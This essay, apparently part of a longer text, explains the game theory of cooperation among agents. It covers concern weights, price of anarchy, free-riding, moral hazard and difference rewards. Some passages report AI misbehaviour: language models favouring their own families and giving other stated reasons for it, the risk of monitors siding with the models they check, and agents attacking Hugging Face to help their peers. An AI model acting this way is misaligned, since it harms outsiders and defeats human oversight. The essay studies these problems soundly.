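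An agent can also put too much weight on the other's harvest. At w = 0.8, Ines would give up 3 units of harvest so that Tomas could gain 1, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.2 × 3. Any weight above 0.5 on the other's harvest can lead an agent to lower the total in this way.

### Predicting a partner and caring about one

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* tests a weight on the other player's payoff in simulations of this game, with the same payoffs. Each agent predicts its partner's next move from their past moves, then compares the expected weighted payoffs of cooperating and defecting. It usually picks the better action, but is more likely to pick the worse one when the two are close. In one version, the agent also estimates how cooperative, responsive, predictable and caring its partner is as they play.

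The agents use active inference, but the costs they weigh are simply negative payoffs. The researchers expect similar results from any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes.

The table shows how often two agents with equal weights both cooperated, over interactions of 100 rounds.

| Weight of both agents | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 1.5% | 19.5% |
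| **0.4** | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| **0.5** | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| **0.7** | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Cooperation rises steeply around the threshold of 0.4, as the payoffs predict. The effect of learning at a weight of 0.3 is more surprising. Without learning, the agents expected their partners to cooperate almost every time, which at this weight is a reason to defect. Learning probably helped by showing them that their partners often defected. With learning, both agents cooperated in about a fifth of rounds, close to the quarter that the random equilibrium predicts.

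Expectations also seem to explain two apparently contradictory results. When an agent with a weight of 0.2 and no learning met a partner with a weight of 0.7, one set of runs produced mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds and another in 1.8%. If an agent with a weight of 0.2 expects its partner to defect, it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it should cooperate about half the time. If it expects its partner to cooperate, it should nearly always defect. The two sets of runs probably gave the agents different default predictions. In this middle range, the same amount of concern can produce either behaviour, depending on what the agent expects its partner to do.

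The study also compared the effects of predicting a partner's behavior and caring about its outcomes. Two selfish agents that didn't learn both defected in every round. When selfish agents could learn about each other, both defected in 96% of rounds, and they never both cooperated. Agents with the same learning method and a weight of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The paper concludes that predicting a partner well doesn't produce cooperation unless the agent also values the partner's outcomes.

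That conclusion is right for these agents, but their design nearly guarantees it. They looked only one round ahead, and in a single round a selfish agent gets more by defecting, whatever it predicts its partner will do. A selfish agent that looks further ahead can cooperate without any concern for its partner if the partner reciprocates, for example by playing *tit-for-tat*, which means copying the other player's last move. Against a tit-for-tat player who is about to cooperate, the agent gets 5 + 1 = 6 over two rounds by defecting twice, but 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating first and defecting afterwards. If it repeats this calculation every round, it keeps putting off the defection and cooperates throughout.

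The planning simulations fit this reasoning, although they used agents with some concern for others. With a weight of 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised an agent's cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner from 47% to 95%. When both agents had a weight of 0.3 and neither played tit-for-tat, planning three rounds ahead reduced mutual cooperation from 19.5% to 14.1%. Cooperating now did little to make such a partner cooperate later, so planning further ahead gave the agent no extra reason to cooperate.

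Unequal concern led to exploitation. An agent with a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that kept defecting, and ended up about 5 units per round behind. Against a partner programmed always to defect, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated on at least 97% of rounds. Cooperating was correct every time under its own objective, because cooperating with a defector was worth 5 × 0.6 = 3 and defecting was worth 1.

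The researchers suggest lowering an agent's weight when its partner shows no concern in return, but they have not tested this. Whether it would help depends on the partner. If the partner will defect whatever happens, withdrawing concern raises the lowest payoff from 0 to 1 but cuts the total from 5 to 2. If the partner looks ahead and wants to keep receiving cooperation, the threat of withdrawal can lead both agents to cooperate, for a total of 6. An agent that cares only about the total may therefore have reason to punish some defectors and tolerate others.

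### When more concern makes the worst case worse

With two farmers, concern above the 0.4 threshold solves the problem, but in larger groups it can create problems that selfish agents would not have. Computer scientists measure how inefficient equilibria can be with the *price of anarchy*, the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price is 1 when every equilibrium is optimal, while a price of 3 means that agents may settle on an outcome that costs three times the minimum.

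Chen and colleagues study this ratio for agents that give some weight to the total. Many of their results concern *congestion games*, in which agents choose resources, such as roads or computers, that become slower as more agents use them. In an example adapted from theirs, Ines, Tomas and Vera each send a boat to market at the same time by one of two routes. A canal takes each boat 2 hours for every boat that uses it, and a lock takes each boat 1 hour for every boat that uses it.

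| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines** | Canal 1, lock 1 | Canals 2 and 3, lock 2 |
| **Tomas** | Canal 2, lock 2 | Canals 3 and 1, lock 3 |
| **Vera** | Canal 3, lock 3 | Canals 1 and 2, lock 1 |

If everyone takes the short route, no boats meet and each journey takes 3 hours, for a total of 9 hours. If everyone takes the long route, every canal has two boats, so each farmer spends 4 hours on each of two canals and 1 hour at a lock, which brings the farmers' combined total to 27 hours.

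Suppose all three are taking the long route and only Ines considers switching. The short route would take her 8 hours instead of 9. But she would now meet both of the others on canal 1 and meet Vera at lock 1, so Vera's journey would take 10 hours instead of 9. Tomas's would still take 9, because he would lose 2 hours on canal 1 and save 2 on canal 3. The total would stay at 27 hours.

A selfish Ines switches to save herself an hour. The short route is quicker for each farmer whatever the others do, so three selfish farmers all take it and reach the lowest possible total. If all three care only about the total, none of them has a reason to switch alone, because that would leave the total unchanged, so the total can stay at three times the optimum. Altruists can get stuck even without this tie. If each canal takes 1.9 hours per boat instead of 2, switching alone raises the total from 25.8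 to 25.9, so an altruist prefers to stay.

The example can be adjusted to any weight by making each canal take 1 + w hours per boat. The long route then takes each farmer 5 + 4w hours when everyone uses it, and the short route takes 2 + w. Ines would save herself w hours by switching alone, but she would raise the total by 1 − w hours. By her objective these effects cancel out, so everyone taking the long route is still an equilibrium, and its cost relative to the optimum is

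(5 + 4w) / (2 + w)

Chen and colleagues prove that this is the highest possible ratio for congestion games in which each resource's delay grows linearly with the number of users and all agents have the same weight. The ratio rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 2.8 at w = 0.5 and 3 for full altruists. These figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game at each weight, so they don't show that more concern increases total delay in every game, or predict what altruists will usually do.

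Full altruists (w = 1) always have a better equilibrium, an outcome with the lowest possible total, because nobody can reduce that total any further. The farmers can therefore stay on the short routes once they are there, but each may refuse to switch first, as Whiff and Poof did when neither pushed. Chen and colleagues explain that a switch by one agent can affect many others, so altruists reject some changes that selfish agents would make and accept more outcomes as stable, including both good and bad ones. The *price of stability*, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst, is at most 2/(1 + w) in these games, so its upper limit falls from 2 for selfish agents to 1 for full altruists.

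The effect of concern on the worst equilibrium depends on the type of game. All the formulas in the table assume that every agent puts the same weight on the total. The formula for agents that each pick one machine covers only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. If equilibria with random choices are included, the highest ratio in those games is at least 2, however much the agents care about the total.

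| Type of game | Highest price of anarchy | From w = 0 to w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Congestion, linear delays** | (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) | 2.5 to 3 |
| **Sharing fixed costs among n agents** | n/(1 − w) | n to no limit |
| **Valid utility games** | 2 | No change |
| **Congestion, linear delays, very many tiny agents** | 4/(3 + 2w − w²) | 1.33 to 1 |
| **Each agent picks one machine from the same list, linear delays, no random choices** | 4/(3 + w) | 1.33 to 1 |

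Sharing fixed costs gives the most extreme result. Suppose ten farmers each pay 5 a day to share an old pump that rents for 50, although a new one that rents for 1 would serve them all just as well. A selfish farmer would leave to rent the new pump for 1, and the others would follow. A full altruist who leaves alone adds 1 to the group's bill, because the other nine still rent the old pump. So the altruists stay, however expensive the old pump is. With these prices, a weight of 0.8 is enough to keep them there.

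In *valid utility games*, agents choose resources that add less to the group's welfare when others have already chosen similar ones. An example might be charities that decide separately where to open clinics. The worst equilibrium may provide as little as half the best possible welfare, and altruism doesn't change this limit.

Concern helps when each agent is too small to make a noticeable difference alone. Suppose many drivers choose between a ring road, which always takes an hour, and a bridge, which takes an hour if everyone uses it, half an hour if half of them do, and so on. Selfish drivers all take the bridge, because it is never slower, and everybody spends an hour. Drivers with a weight of 1 also count the delay they cause to others, so only half of them take the bridge and the average journey falls to 45 minutes, the lowest possible. At w = 0.5, two thirds take the bridge and the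 average is about 47 minutes. Altruists don't get stuck as the three boats did, because traffic can shift by tiny amounts, each of which lowers total travel time.

Groups can also contain both altruists and egoists. In the games where each agent picks one machine, if a share f of the agents are full altruists and the rest are selfish, the highest price of anarchy is (4 − 2f)/(3 − f), again counting only equilibria without random choices. It falls from 1.33 when everyone is selfish to 1.2 when half are altruists and 1 when all are. For linear congestion games in general, Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit of 7 for mixtures of full altruists and egoists, compared with 3 for altruists alone. Real mixtures may do much better than this limit, but a guarantee for a group with equal concern may not hold once some members care more than others.

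### Enough concern to help but not to hold back

In the boat and pump examples, altruists do badly because they settle on one equilibrium when a better one exists. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) also argues that altruistic preferences can create coordination problems that selfish agents would not have. Its more troubling claim for partial altruists is that, even without a coordination problem, total welfare may be lower when agents care somewhat about others but more about themselves than when they are selfish.

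In this invented example, Ann and Ben take a class in which the teacher grades on a curve, so if one does better, the other's grade may fall. Ann decides whether to lend Ben her notes, and Ben decides whether to revise lightly or hard. Neither knows the other's decision in advance. The first number in each cell is Ann's utility and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben revises lightly | Ben revises hard |
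|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps her notes** | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **Ann lends her notes** | 9, 13 | 3, 16 |

If both are selfish, Ann keeps her notes whatever Ben does. Without the notes, working hard isn't worth it for Ben, so he revises lightly and the total is 20.

Now each student puts a weight of 0.3 on the other's payoff and 0.7 on their own. If Ben revises lightly, Ann values lending the notes at 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 13 = 10.2 and keeping them at 10. If he revises hard, she values lending at 6.9 and keeping at 5.5, so she lends either way. With the notes, Ben values revising hard at 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 3 = 12.1 and revising lightly at 11.8, so he revises hard. This is the only equilibrium. Its total payoff is 19, compared with 20 for selfish students, and Ann gets 3 instead of 10.

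Ann cares enough to make a small sacrifice that helps Ben a lot, but Ben doesn't care enough to give up a gain when Ann loses twice as much from it. If both had a weight of 0.5, Ann would still lend and Ben would revise lightly, giving the highest possible total, 22. With these numbers, the total is certain to fall only for weights between a quarter and a third, so the example shows that partial concern can lower the total, not that it usually does. It is also a reason not to assume that more concern always brings a group closer to its optimum.

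### Concern for some agents and not others

Most people care more about some people than others, which a single weight for everyone else can't represent. A small difference in concern can produce a large difference in treatment. Suppose Ines puts a weight of 0.45 on her relatives' harvests and 0.15 on strangers' harvests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she cooperates with every relative, because 0.45 is above both thresholds, and defects against every stranger, because 0.15 is below both.

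Language models may also differ in how they treat one another. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) compared GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They define *welfare regard* as a disposition to consider, for another agent's own sake, whether one's actions could help or hurt it, if it is the kind of thing that can be helped or hurt. Since they could observe only behaviour, they measured *apparent* regard, meaning actions consistent with this disposition.

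The models acted in seven settings, and what counted as apparent regard depended on the setting:

- As a manager, a model could comfort an AI assistant that had received hostile comments on its code, or report the reviewer.
- In three settings with a coworker, one of which was a shared queue for computing time, it could give up resources that the other agent needed.
- As a peer, it could comfort or help an agent that was struggling with a mathematical proof.
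- As a researcher, it could object to an experiment that might harm another model, or add a safeguard such as a way for the subject to leave.
- As a monitor, it could step in when one agent was abusing another.

On average, Claude showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models between 27% and 32%. These averages combine very different results. Grok, for instance, was the most willing to give up its place in the queue but almost never comforted anyone in the manager and peer settings.

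Each model also received a label identifying the model it was dealing with. Averaged across the settings, the rate at which a model showed apparent regard for others differed by up to 13 percentage points between its own family of models and other families. Claude and Gemini favoured their own families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families. Within a single setting, a model's treatment of different recipients varied by up to 75 points.

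In one of the coworker settings, Cassel and colleagues tested the effect of an agent's label separately from that of the model behind it. Claude shared resources 51% of the time with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with a Claude agent labelled as GPT-5.5. Only the label had a robust effect. Claude usually gave other reasons for its choices. It mostly said that sharing with agents labelled as Claude was efficient, and that it refused others because it needed to focus on its own task.

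Some of Claude's other behaviour is closer to what a concern weight predicts. In the half of the monitoring test conversations where the number of other conversations left unreviewed affected its decision, Claude always intervened when that number was below three, and did so less often as it rose towards 200. It was also much more likely to help a peer that expressed severe distress. But it showed more concern for experimental subjects with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is a fact about the recipient rather than about how much a particular action would help it. Even a good estimate of a model's concern weight in one relationship may therefore be a poor guide to its weight in another.

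The measurements do not establish that any of these models cares about another model. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour could come from human norms, general helpfulness, an aversion to signs of distress or an assumption that the agents share a goal. Language models may also have no welfare to care about, and the researchers had to assume that what is good for people, such as kindness, is good for models. The models may have suspected that they were being tested, although they said so in less than 1% of transcripts. The researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude, so independent replication would be valuable, especially of Claude's lead.

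The evidence for favouritism also needs careful interpretation. Claude favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, but the result in the monitor setting did not replicate. Gemini's preference came mainly from the manager and peer settings. A model might also reasonably trust others of its own kind more if it can predict their behaviour better. That could justify some differences in cooperation, though it seems a poor reason to offer less comfort to an agent in distress.

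Another difficulty is that an agent's generosity may burden someone else. When a model gives up its place in the computing queue, it delays the work of the person who assigned the task. In the farmers' game, Ines's concern for others reduced her own harvest, so her weight measured her own sacrifice. When an agent works for a user, a high weight on its peers may simply reflect too little concern for that user.

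Even when all members of a group care about each other, their concern can harm outsiders. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, two guilty prisoners who care enough about each other both stay silent, which is the best joint outcome for them but not for their victims. Cassel and colleagues raise the same worry about AI safety methods that use one model to check another, which fail if the monitor sides with the model it is checking.

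In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". It is unclear whether they cared about one another or treated the whole group as a single self, but either way their helpfulness did not extend to Hugging Face.

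## Free-riding and the limits of a shared reward

Even an agent that cares about everyone may doubt that its own contribution to a large project matters. Suppose ten farmers in a valley can each pay towards a flood bank that will protect every field. A farmer who pays nothing will be as safe as the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three features that make free-riding likely. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing probably costs a member more than they get back from it, and one member's decision has little effect on the others' decisions.

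Farmers who enjoy a flood bank's protection while others pay for it are free-riding. If nobody pays, there is no bank and nobody is free-riding, although the same incentive to let others pay caused the failure.

A farmer such as Vera may also fail to pay because she has no money. To an observer, inability to pay can look just like unwillingness, so Yadav and colleagues automated parts of their agents' work to tell the two apart.

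The farmers may also fail because they lack information, as when Ines and Tomas want to meet but choose different gates. A phone call would solve that problem, but telling a free-rider that everyone else has paid gives them no new reason to pay.

Finally, a refusal may be justified. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system to entertain the street, then demand that everybody take a turn running it. He thought that people who never asked for the entertainment could fairly refuse, even if they had enjoyed it. His critics reply with the example of a village that needs a fence to keep out tigers. For each villager, the protection is worth far more than the effort of helping to build the fence, the work is shared fairly, and no fence could protect only those who help. Refusing to help then does seem unfair. Most of the farmers need the flood bank as the villagers need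 the fence, but a farmer whose field is on a hill does not.

### A public goods game

Economists study free-riding with a simple game. Ten agents hold 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool. A referee multiplies the pool by five and shares it equally among all ten, whatever they contributed. If an agent contributes c tokens and the pool receives C in total, the agent ends up with

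20 − c + 5C/10

The table shows the results when each agent contributes either everything or nothing.

| | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten contribute** | 100 | – | 1,000 |
| **Nine contribute** | 90 | 110 | 920 |
| **One contributes** | 10 | 30 | 280 |
| **Nobody contributes** | – | 20 | 200 |

A token is worth 1 to an agent who keeps it. If the agent puts it in the pool, it returns 0.5 to that agent and 5 to the group as a whole. A selfish agent therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do, and ten selfish agents get 20 each when they could have had 100 each by contributing everything.

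In this game, an agent that cares only about the total contributes everything whatever the others do, so it never free-rides. Much less concern for the total is enough to produce the same behavior. If an agent puts weight w on the total and 1 − w on its own payoff, each token it contributes changes its objective by 4w − 0.5(1 − w), which is positive if w is above 1/9. In the farmers' Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent needs a weight of 2/3 on the total to cooperate with a cooperator.

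But a lone altruist gets 10 while the other nine get 30 each. The altruist's contribution raises the total payoff from 200 to 280 but lowers the lowest payoff from 20 to 10. An agent that wanted to raise the lowest payoff would keep its tokens if it expected nobody else to contribute.

### When a contribution may be superfluous

In the public goods game, every token contributed does the same amount of good. Many projects instead need a certain level of support, and anything beyond that adds nothing. Suppose the flood bank will stand only if at least eight of the ten farmers pay 20 tokens each, and is worth 60 tokens to each farmer. If fewer than eight pay, those who paid lose their tokens. The farmers' total is 640 if exactly eight pay, 600 if all ten pay, and 200 if nobody does.

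Ines cares only about this total. Her payment brings the group 600 if exactly seven others pay, and otherwise wastes 20. She should therefore pay if the chance of exactly seven is above 1/30. If each of the other nine pays independently with probability q, that chance is

36 × q⁷ × (1 − q)²

She should pay if q is between about 43% and 97%. Below that range, she expects the project to fail even if she pays, and above it, she expects it to succeed without her.

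An agent that cares only about the total can free-ride in a threshold game. If Ines rightly expects eight others to pay, she doesn't pay and gets a flood bank at their expense, although her motive is to save the group 20 tokens. But the others may reason the same way, and if all ten are sure that enough others will pay, nobody pays and the group loses the bank. Once they expect this outcome, none of them can improve it alone, because a single payment would be wasted. Whiff and Poof were in the same position when neither pushed.

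*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) describes a threshold game as a free-riding dilemma "wrapped around a coordination problem". If the farmers all care about the total, the dilemma disappears but the coordination problem remains. They could solve it by choosing which eight will pay, perhaps by drawing lots, since those who pay end up with 60 and the other two with 80.

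In the eighteenth century, David Hume noticed that group size matters. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. He thought it very difficult, and indeed impossible, for a thousand people to do the same.

### "My contribution makes no difference"

A member of a very large group might argue as follows:

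1. The outcome will be the same whether or not I contribute.
2. If so, my contribution does no good.
3. Contributing has a cost.
4. So I should not contribute.

Nothing in this argument depends on being selfish, so an altruist might accept it too.

The usual reply appeals to expected value. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore small chances of large effects. Shelly Kagan developed the point in 2011 with the example of a shop that orders chickens in crates of 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order for another crate. A customer who has no idea how close the shop is to its next order therefore has a 1/25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is an order for one chicken, as if the shop replaced each bird separately.

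The same calculation can support contributing to a public good. Suppose a thousand households can each pay 1 towards a project that needs 600 payments and is worth 5 to every household. If a household thinks every number of other payments from 0 to 999 is equally likely, its own payment has a 1/1,000 chance of securing benefits worth 5,000 in total. The expected total benefit is therefore 5, which is more than the cost of 1.

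Mark Budolfson objects that people often know more than this. Real supply chains have waste and spare stock, which can absorb one customer's choice, and a customer may have good reason to think that sales are far from the next trigger. In the household example, suppose each of the other households will pay with an independent probability of 70%. About 700 payments will almost certainly arrive, and the chance of exactly 599 is less than one in a hundred billion, so an altruistic household should keep its money.

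The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it depends on a very confident forecast. Suppose the household doesn't know the general level of support, and thinks any rate from 50% to 90% is equally likely. Its chance of being decisive rises to about 1/400, and the expected benefit of its payment is 12.5. The forecast of 70% also holds only while most households don't act on the no-difference argument. The expected-value reply therefore works when the result is in doubt, but not when a household has strong evidence that the project has plenty of support or hardly any.

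Julia Nefsky raises a different problem, that a single contribution may make no difference at all. Parfit imagined a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. One extra pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If what matters is how thirsty the men feel, perhaps no single pint makes a difference, and its expected benefit is zero rather than small. Kagan replied that some pint must make a difference, because otherwise all of them together could not. Nefsky denies that this follows, since a row of paint samples can run from red to orange even though nobody can tell any sample from its neighbour. She proposes that a contribution can help bring about a result without making a difference to it.

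An agent with a numerical objective may avoid this puzzle, depending on how its designer defines the objective. If the agent maximises the volume of water the men receive, giving each of a thousand men a thousandth of a pint adds a whole pint to the total. If it minimises the thirst they report, an extra pint may not change the total.

According to the encyclopedia, expected harm probably doesn't explain what is wrong with free-riding anyway. One more person who enjoys clean air without paying for it does almost no harm, and plenty of innocent actions carry a small risk of harm. The more common complaint is that free-riders are unfair, because they claim a privilege that depends on others not claiming it. This complaint is a problem for any view that only people's welfare matters. But if nobody contributes, nobody is exploiting anyone else's contribution, so the group may suffer a disaster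 without any member treating the others unfairly.

### Moral hazard in teams

The referee in the public goods game can see who contributed. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which others can see the team's output but not each member's effort. *Moral hazard* here means the resulting temptation to slack.

Suppose Ines and Tomas produce an output equal to their total effort, and an effort of e costs a person e²/2. The surplus is the output minus both costs:

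e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 − e₂²/2

At effort e, a little more effort adds to output at a rate of 1 and to cost at a rate of e, so the surplus is highest when both choose an effort of 1. Output is then 2, the costs are 0.5 each, and the surplus is 1. If they share the output equally, each receives only half of what their extra effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 0.5. Output falls to 1, the costs fall to 0.125 each, and the surplus falls to 0.75.

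Larger teams fall much further short of the best possible surplus. If n people share the reward equally, each chooses an effort of 1/n, and the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n), while the best possible is n/2. Ten people produce a surplus of 0.95 when they could have produced 5.

Holmstrom proved that no other way of dividing the output solves the problem. If a rule always pays out exactly what the team produces, the best levels of effort cannot be an equilibrium. Border's lecture notes on the proof, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), explain why. When output falls slightly, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each person. In a team of two, a shortfall of 0.01 means cutting each person's pay by about 0.01, or 0.02 in total. But the team has lost only 0.01, so the other 0.01 has to go to somebody outside the team.

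Paying each member the full output would restore the right incentive, since each would choose an effort of 1. But the team would produce 2 and have to pay out 4. An outside owner could instead pay each member 0.9 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. A member who works then gains 0.4 after the cost of effort, and one who slacks gains nothing. Holmstrom concludes that firms with some outside ownership have an advantage over partnerships, because an owner can run schemes that don't pay out exactly what the team produces.

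These schemes have their own problems. Reaching the target alone would take more effort than it is worth to either Ines or Tomas, so it is also an equilibrium for neither to work. The owner keeps 0.2 if output reaches 2, but 1.99 if it stops at 1.99, and so could profit by bribing one of them to fall just short. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally produce the best effort when members dislike risk. He proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. It works in more cases than any other contract that keeps the money within the team.

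Concern for others can replace some of the missing incentive. If Ines and Tomas share the output equally and each puts a weight of w on the total surplus, each chooses an effort of (1 + w)/2. Full altruists (w = 1) choose 1 without an owner having to threaten them. Some language models respond to private incentives much as the theory predicts. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) found that three models stopped helping a partner close to the point where their own share no longer covered the cost.

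### Giving every agent the whole reward

Holmstrom's budget limit doesn't apply when a designer trains artificial agents. A training reward is only a number, so if two agents produce an output of 2, the designer can reward each with the full 2 without having to fund the extra 2. Each agent's reward is then the total output, so neither gains by free-riding at the other's expense.

The designer still faces the *credit assignment problem*, working out how much each agent's action contributed to the result. Suppose ten agents play the public goods game and receive a shared reward of 920 in one round and 1,000 in the next. An agent that has changed its behaviour can't tell from the reward whether its own change or another agent's caused the improvement.

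A shared reward can produce a *lazy agent*. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) give the example of two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. One becomes the better scorer. The team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. To prevent this, they train a separate value estimate for each agent, based on what that agent observes, and add the estimates together to predict the team's reward. After training, each agent can act on its own estimate. In a range of two-player maze tasks, agents trained this way did better than both a single central learner and agents that learned separately from the team reward.

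Laziness of this kind is different from free-riding. The weaker footballer saves nothing by standing still and would gain as much as its teammate from an extra goal. The laziness comes from what the training teaches and may have little to do with incentives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of language-model agents that took turns solving mathematical problems, one planning and the other calculating. After training on a shared reward, the second agent often returned a blank response or repeated what the planner had written, and the pair's score on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

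Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divided each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns. A turn in a two-turn conversation counted twice as much as one in a four-turn conversation that earned the same reward. Training therefore favoured short conversations, in which an agent often did little. Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it.

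*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes shared rewards as encouraging free-riding among language-model agents. The term is more accurate when each agent is also penalized for its own effort, for instance for writing long answers, because it can then reduce its penalty by leaving the work to its partner.

### Difference rewards

Instead of the whole team reward, a designer can give each agent the difference that its action made:

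Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ)

Here G(a) is the value of the joint objective when every agent acts, and G(a₋ᵢ) is its value when a fixed default, such as doing nothing, replaces agent i's action. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a reward of this kind "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

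Difference rewards stay aligned with the total because nothing agent i does can affect the second term. If a change in the agent's action raises G by 3, the agent's reward also rises by 3. The full team reward has the same property, but it varies with everyone's actions. Subtracting the reward the team would have received without the agent removes much of that noise.

Wolpert and colleagues tested this with 168 simulated agents, each of which chose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors was worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group, which is highest when six agents come. For the case where all seven nights mattered equally, the table gives the group's average weekly reward in a typical run after 2,000 weeks.

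| What each agent received | Group's reward |
|---|---|
| **An equal share of its own night's value** | 3.25 |
| **The whole group's reward** | 6.01 |
| **Its difference reward** | 13.05 |

Sharing each night's value equally gave agents the wrong incentive. If 23 agents are already coming, one more lowers the night's value by about 0.06 but still receives a share of about 0.02. The difference reward for that visit would be −0.06. Agents that received the whole group's reward eventually found the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards.

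The arrangement with the highest total reward had six agents come on each of six nights and the other 132 crowd into the seventh. If the agents were people, most of them would have a miserable evening. Difference rewards steer agents towards whatever objective the designer chooses, even one that ignores how benefits are distributed.

Difference rewards also have the same coordination problems as the shared objective. In the flood bank game, if exactly eight farmers pay, each of those eight has a difference reward of 580. If all ten pay, each has a reward of −20, because the bank would have stood without that farmer's payment. Each then has good reason to withdraw, but if all ten do so at once, the bank is lost. If nobody pays, a farmer who starts paying alone also gets −20. Wolpert and colleagues claim that a system with aligned rewards cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons, in which individual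 incentives ruin a shared resource. Alignment removes the conflict between each agent's reward and the total, but the agents can still settle on a poor outcome that none can improve alone.

The designer also needs to know what would have happened without each agent. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces a simulator that can replay a moment of a forest fire with and without one agent's intervention, while keeping the random events the same. The eight agents represented ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Training them on difference rewards instead of a shared reward lowered the average burn score, a measure of how long each part of the map burned, from 26.6% to 20.9%.

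Few real systems allow such replays, so designers often train a neural network to estimate each agent's contribution. In the same simulator, agents trained on such estimates did no better than agents with a shared reward. Moghaddasi then examined four of the networks and found that they predicted the team's results well but overstated the credit due to individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. Accurate predictions of a team's results are therefore weak evidence that a network estimates each agent's contribution correctly.

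### Paying people to tell the truth

Difference rewards also require the designer to know the value of each outcome. When that value depends on what people privately want, somebody has to ask them, and they may lie. Suppose that, after paying their shares of the cost of a new pump, Ines would be 20 better off in money terms, Tomas 10 better off and Vera 20 worse off. The total gain is 10, so a planner who wants the highest total should buy the pump. But if the planner adds up what the farmers report, Vera can stop the purchase by claiming a loss of 100.

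The economist Theodore Groves published a solution in 1973. The planner buys the pump if the reported total is positive, and pays each farmer the sum of the *others'* reported gains. If all three report honestly, Vera receives 30, Tomas receives nothing, and Ines pays 10 because the other two lose a total of 10. Each farmer ends up with 10, which is the total gain. Since the payment adds the others' reported gains to the farmer's own gain, even a selfish farmer wants the planner to choose whatever gives the highest total. Reporting honestly is therefore the best reply to any reports the others make.

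This is Holmstrom's solution of paying everyone the full output, and it has the same flaw, because the planner pays out 20 more than the farmers pay in. In a common variant, each farmer also pays the total the others could have had without that farmer. Ines still pays 10, and Tomas and Vera neither pay nor receive anything. This leaves each farmer with a difference reward, which is 10 for Ines, 10 for Tomas and −20 for Vera. The planner no longer needs outside money but has 10 left over, and promising to return it to the farmers could give them a new reason to lie. If the planner gives it to outsiders, the three farmers together gain nothing from the pump.

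People can also gain by lying together when none of them could gain by lying alone. Suppose Vera would lose 50, so the pump would lower the total by 20. Under the variant, Ines could still get the pump by claiming a gain of 100, but she would have to pay 40 for a pump worth 20 to her. But if Ines and Tomas both claim 100, neither claim changes the decision by itself, so neither of them pays. They gain 30 between them, and Vera loses 50.

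The mechanism also depends on the sum of utilities, because it works by adding others' gains to one's own. It cannot make a selfish farmer pursue the highest minimum utility in this way. It also treats a unit of money as equally valuable to everyone. If Vera is poor, a loss of 20 may harm her more than a gain of 30 helps the other two, and even honest reports of what the pump is worth in money will not show this.

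### Sustaining contributions without shared values

People often contribute to public goods even though they want different things and no planner calculates their payments. One reason is that they expect to meet again. Suppose the ten agents in the public goods game all contribute until somebody free-rides, and after that nobody contributes. A free-rider gains 10 once, by getting 110 instead of 100, and then loses 80 in every later round. If the probability of another round is always more than 1/9, a selfish agent does better by contributing.

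The threat is crude, because one mistake ends cooperation for everybody. It also doesn't guarantee that cooperation will start, since contributing nothing in every round is an equilibrium too.

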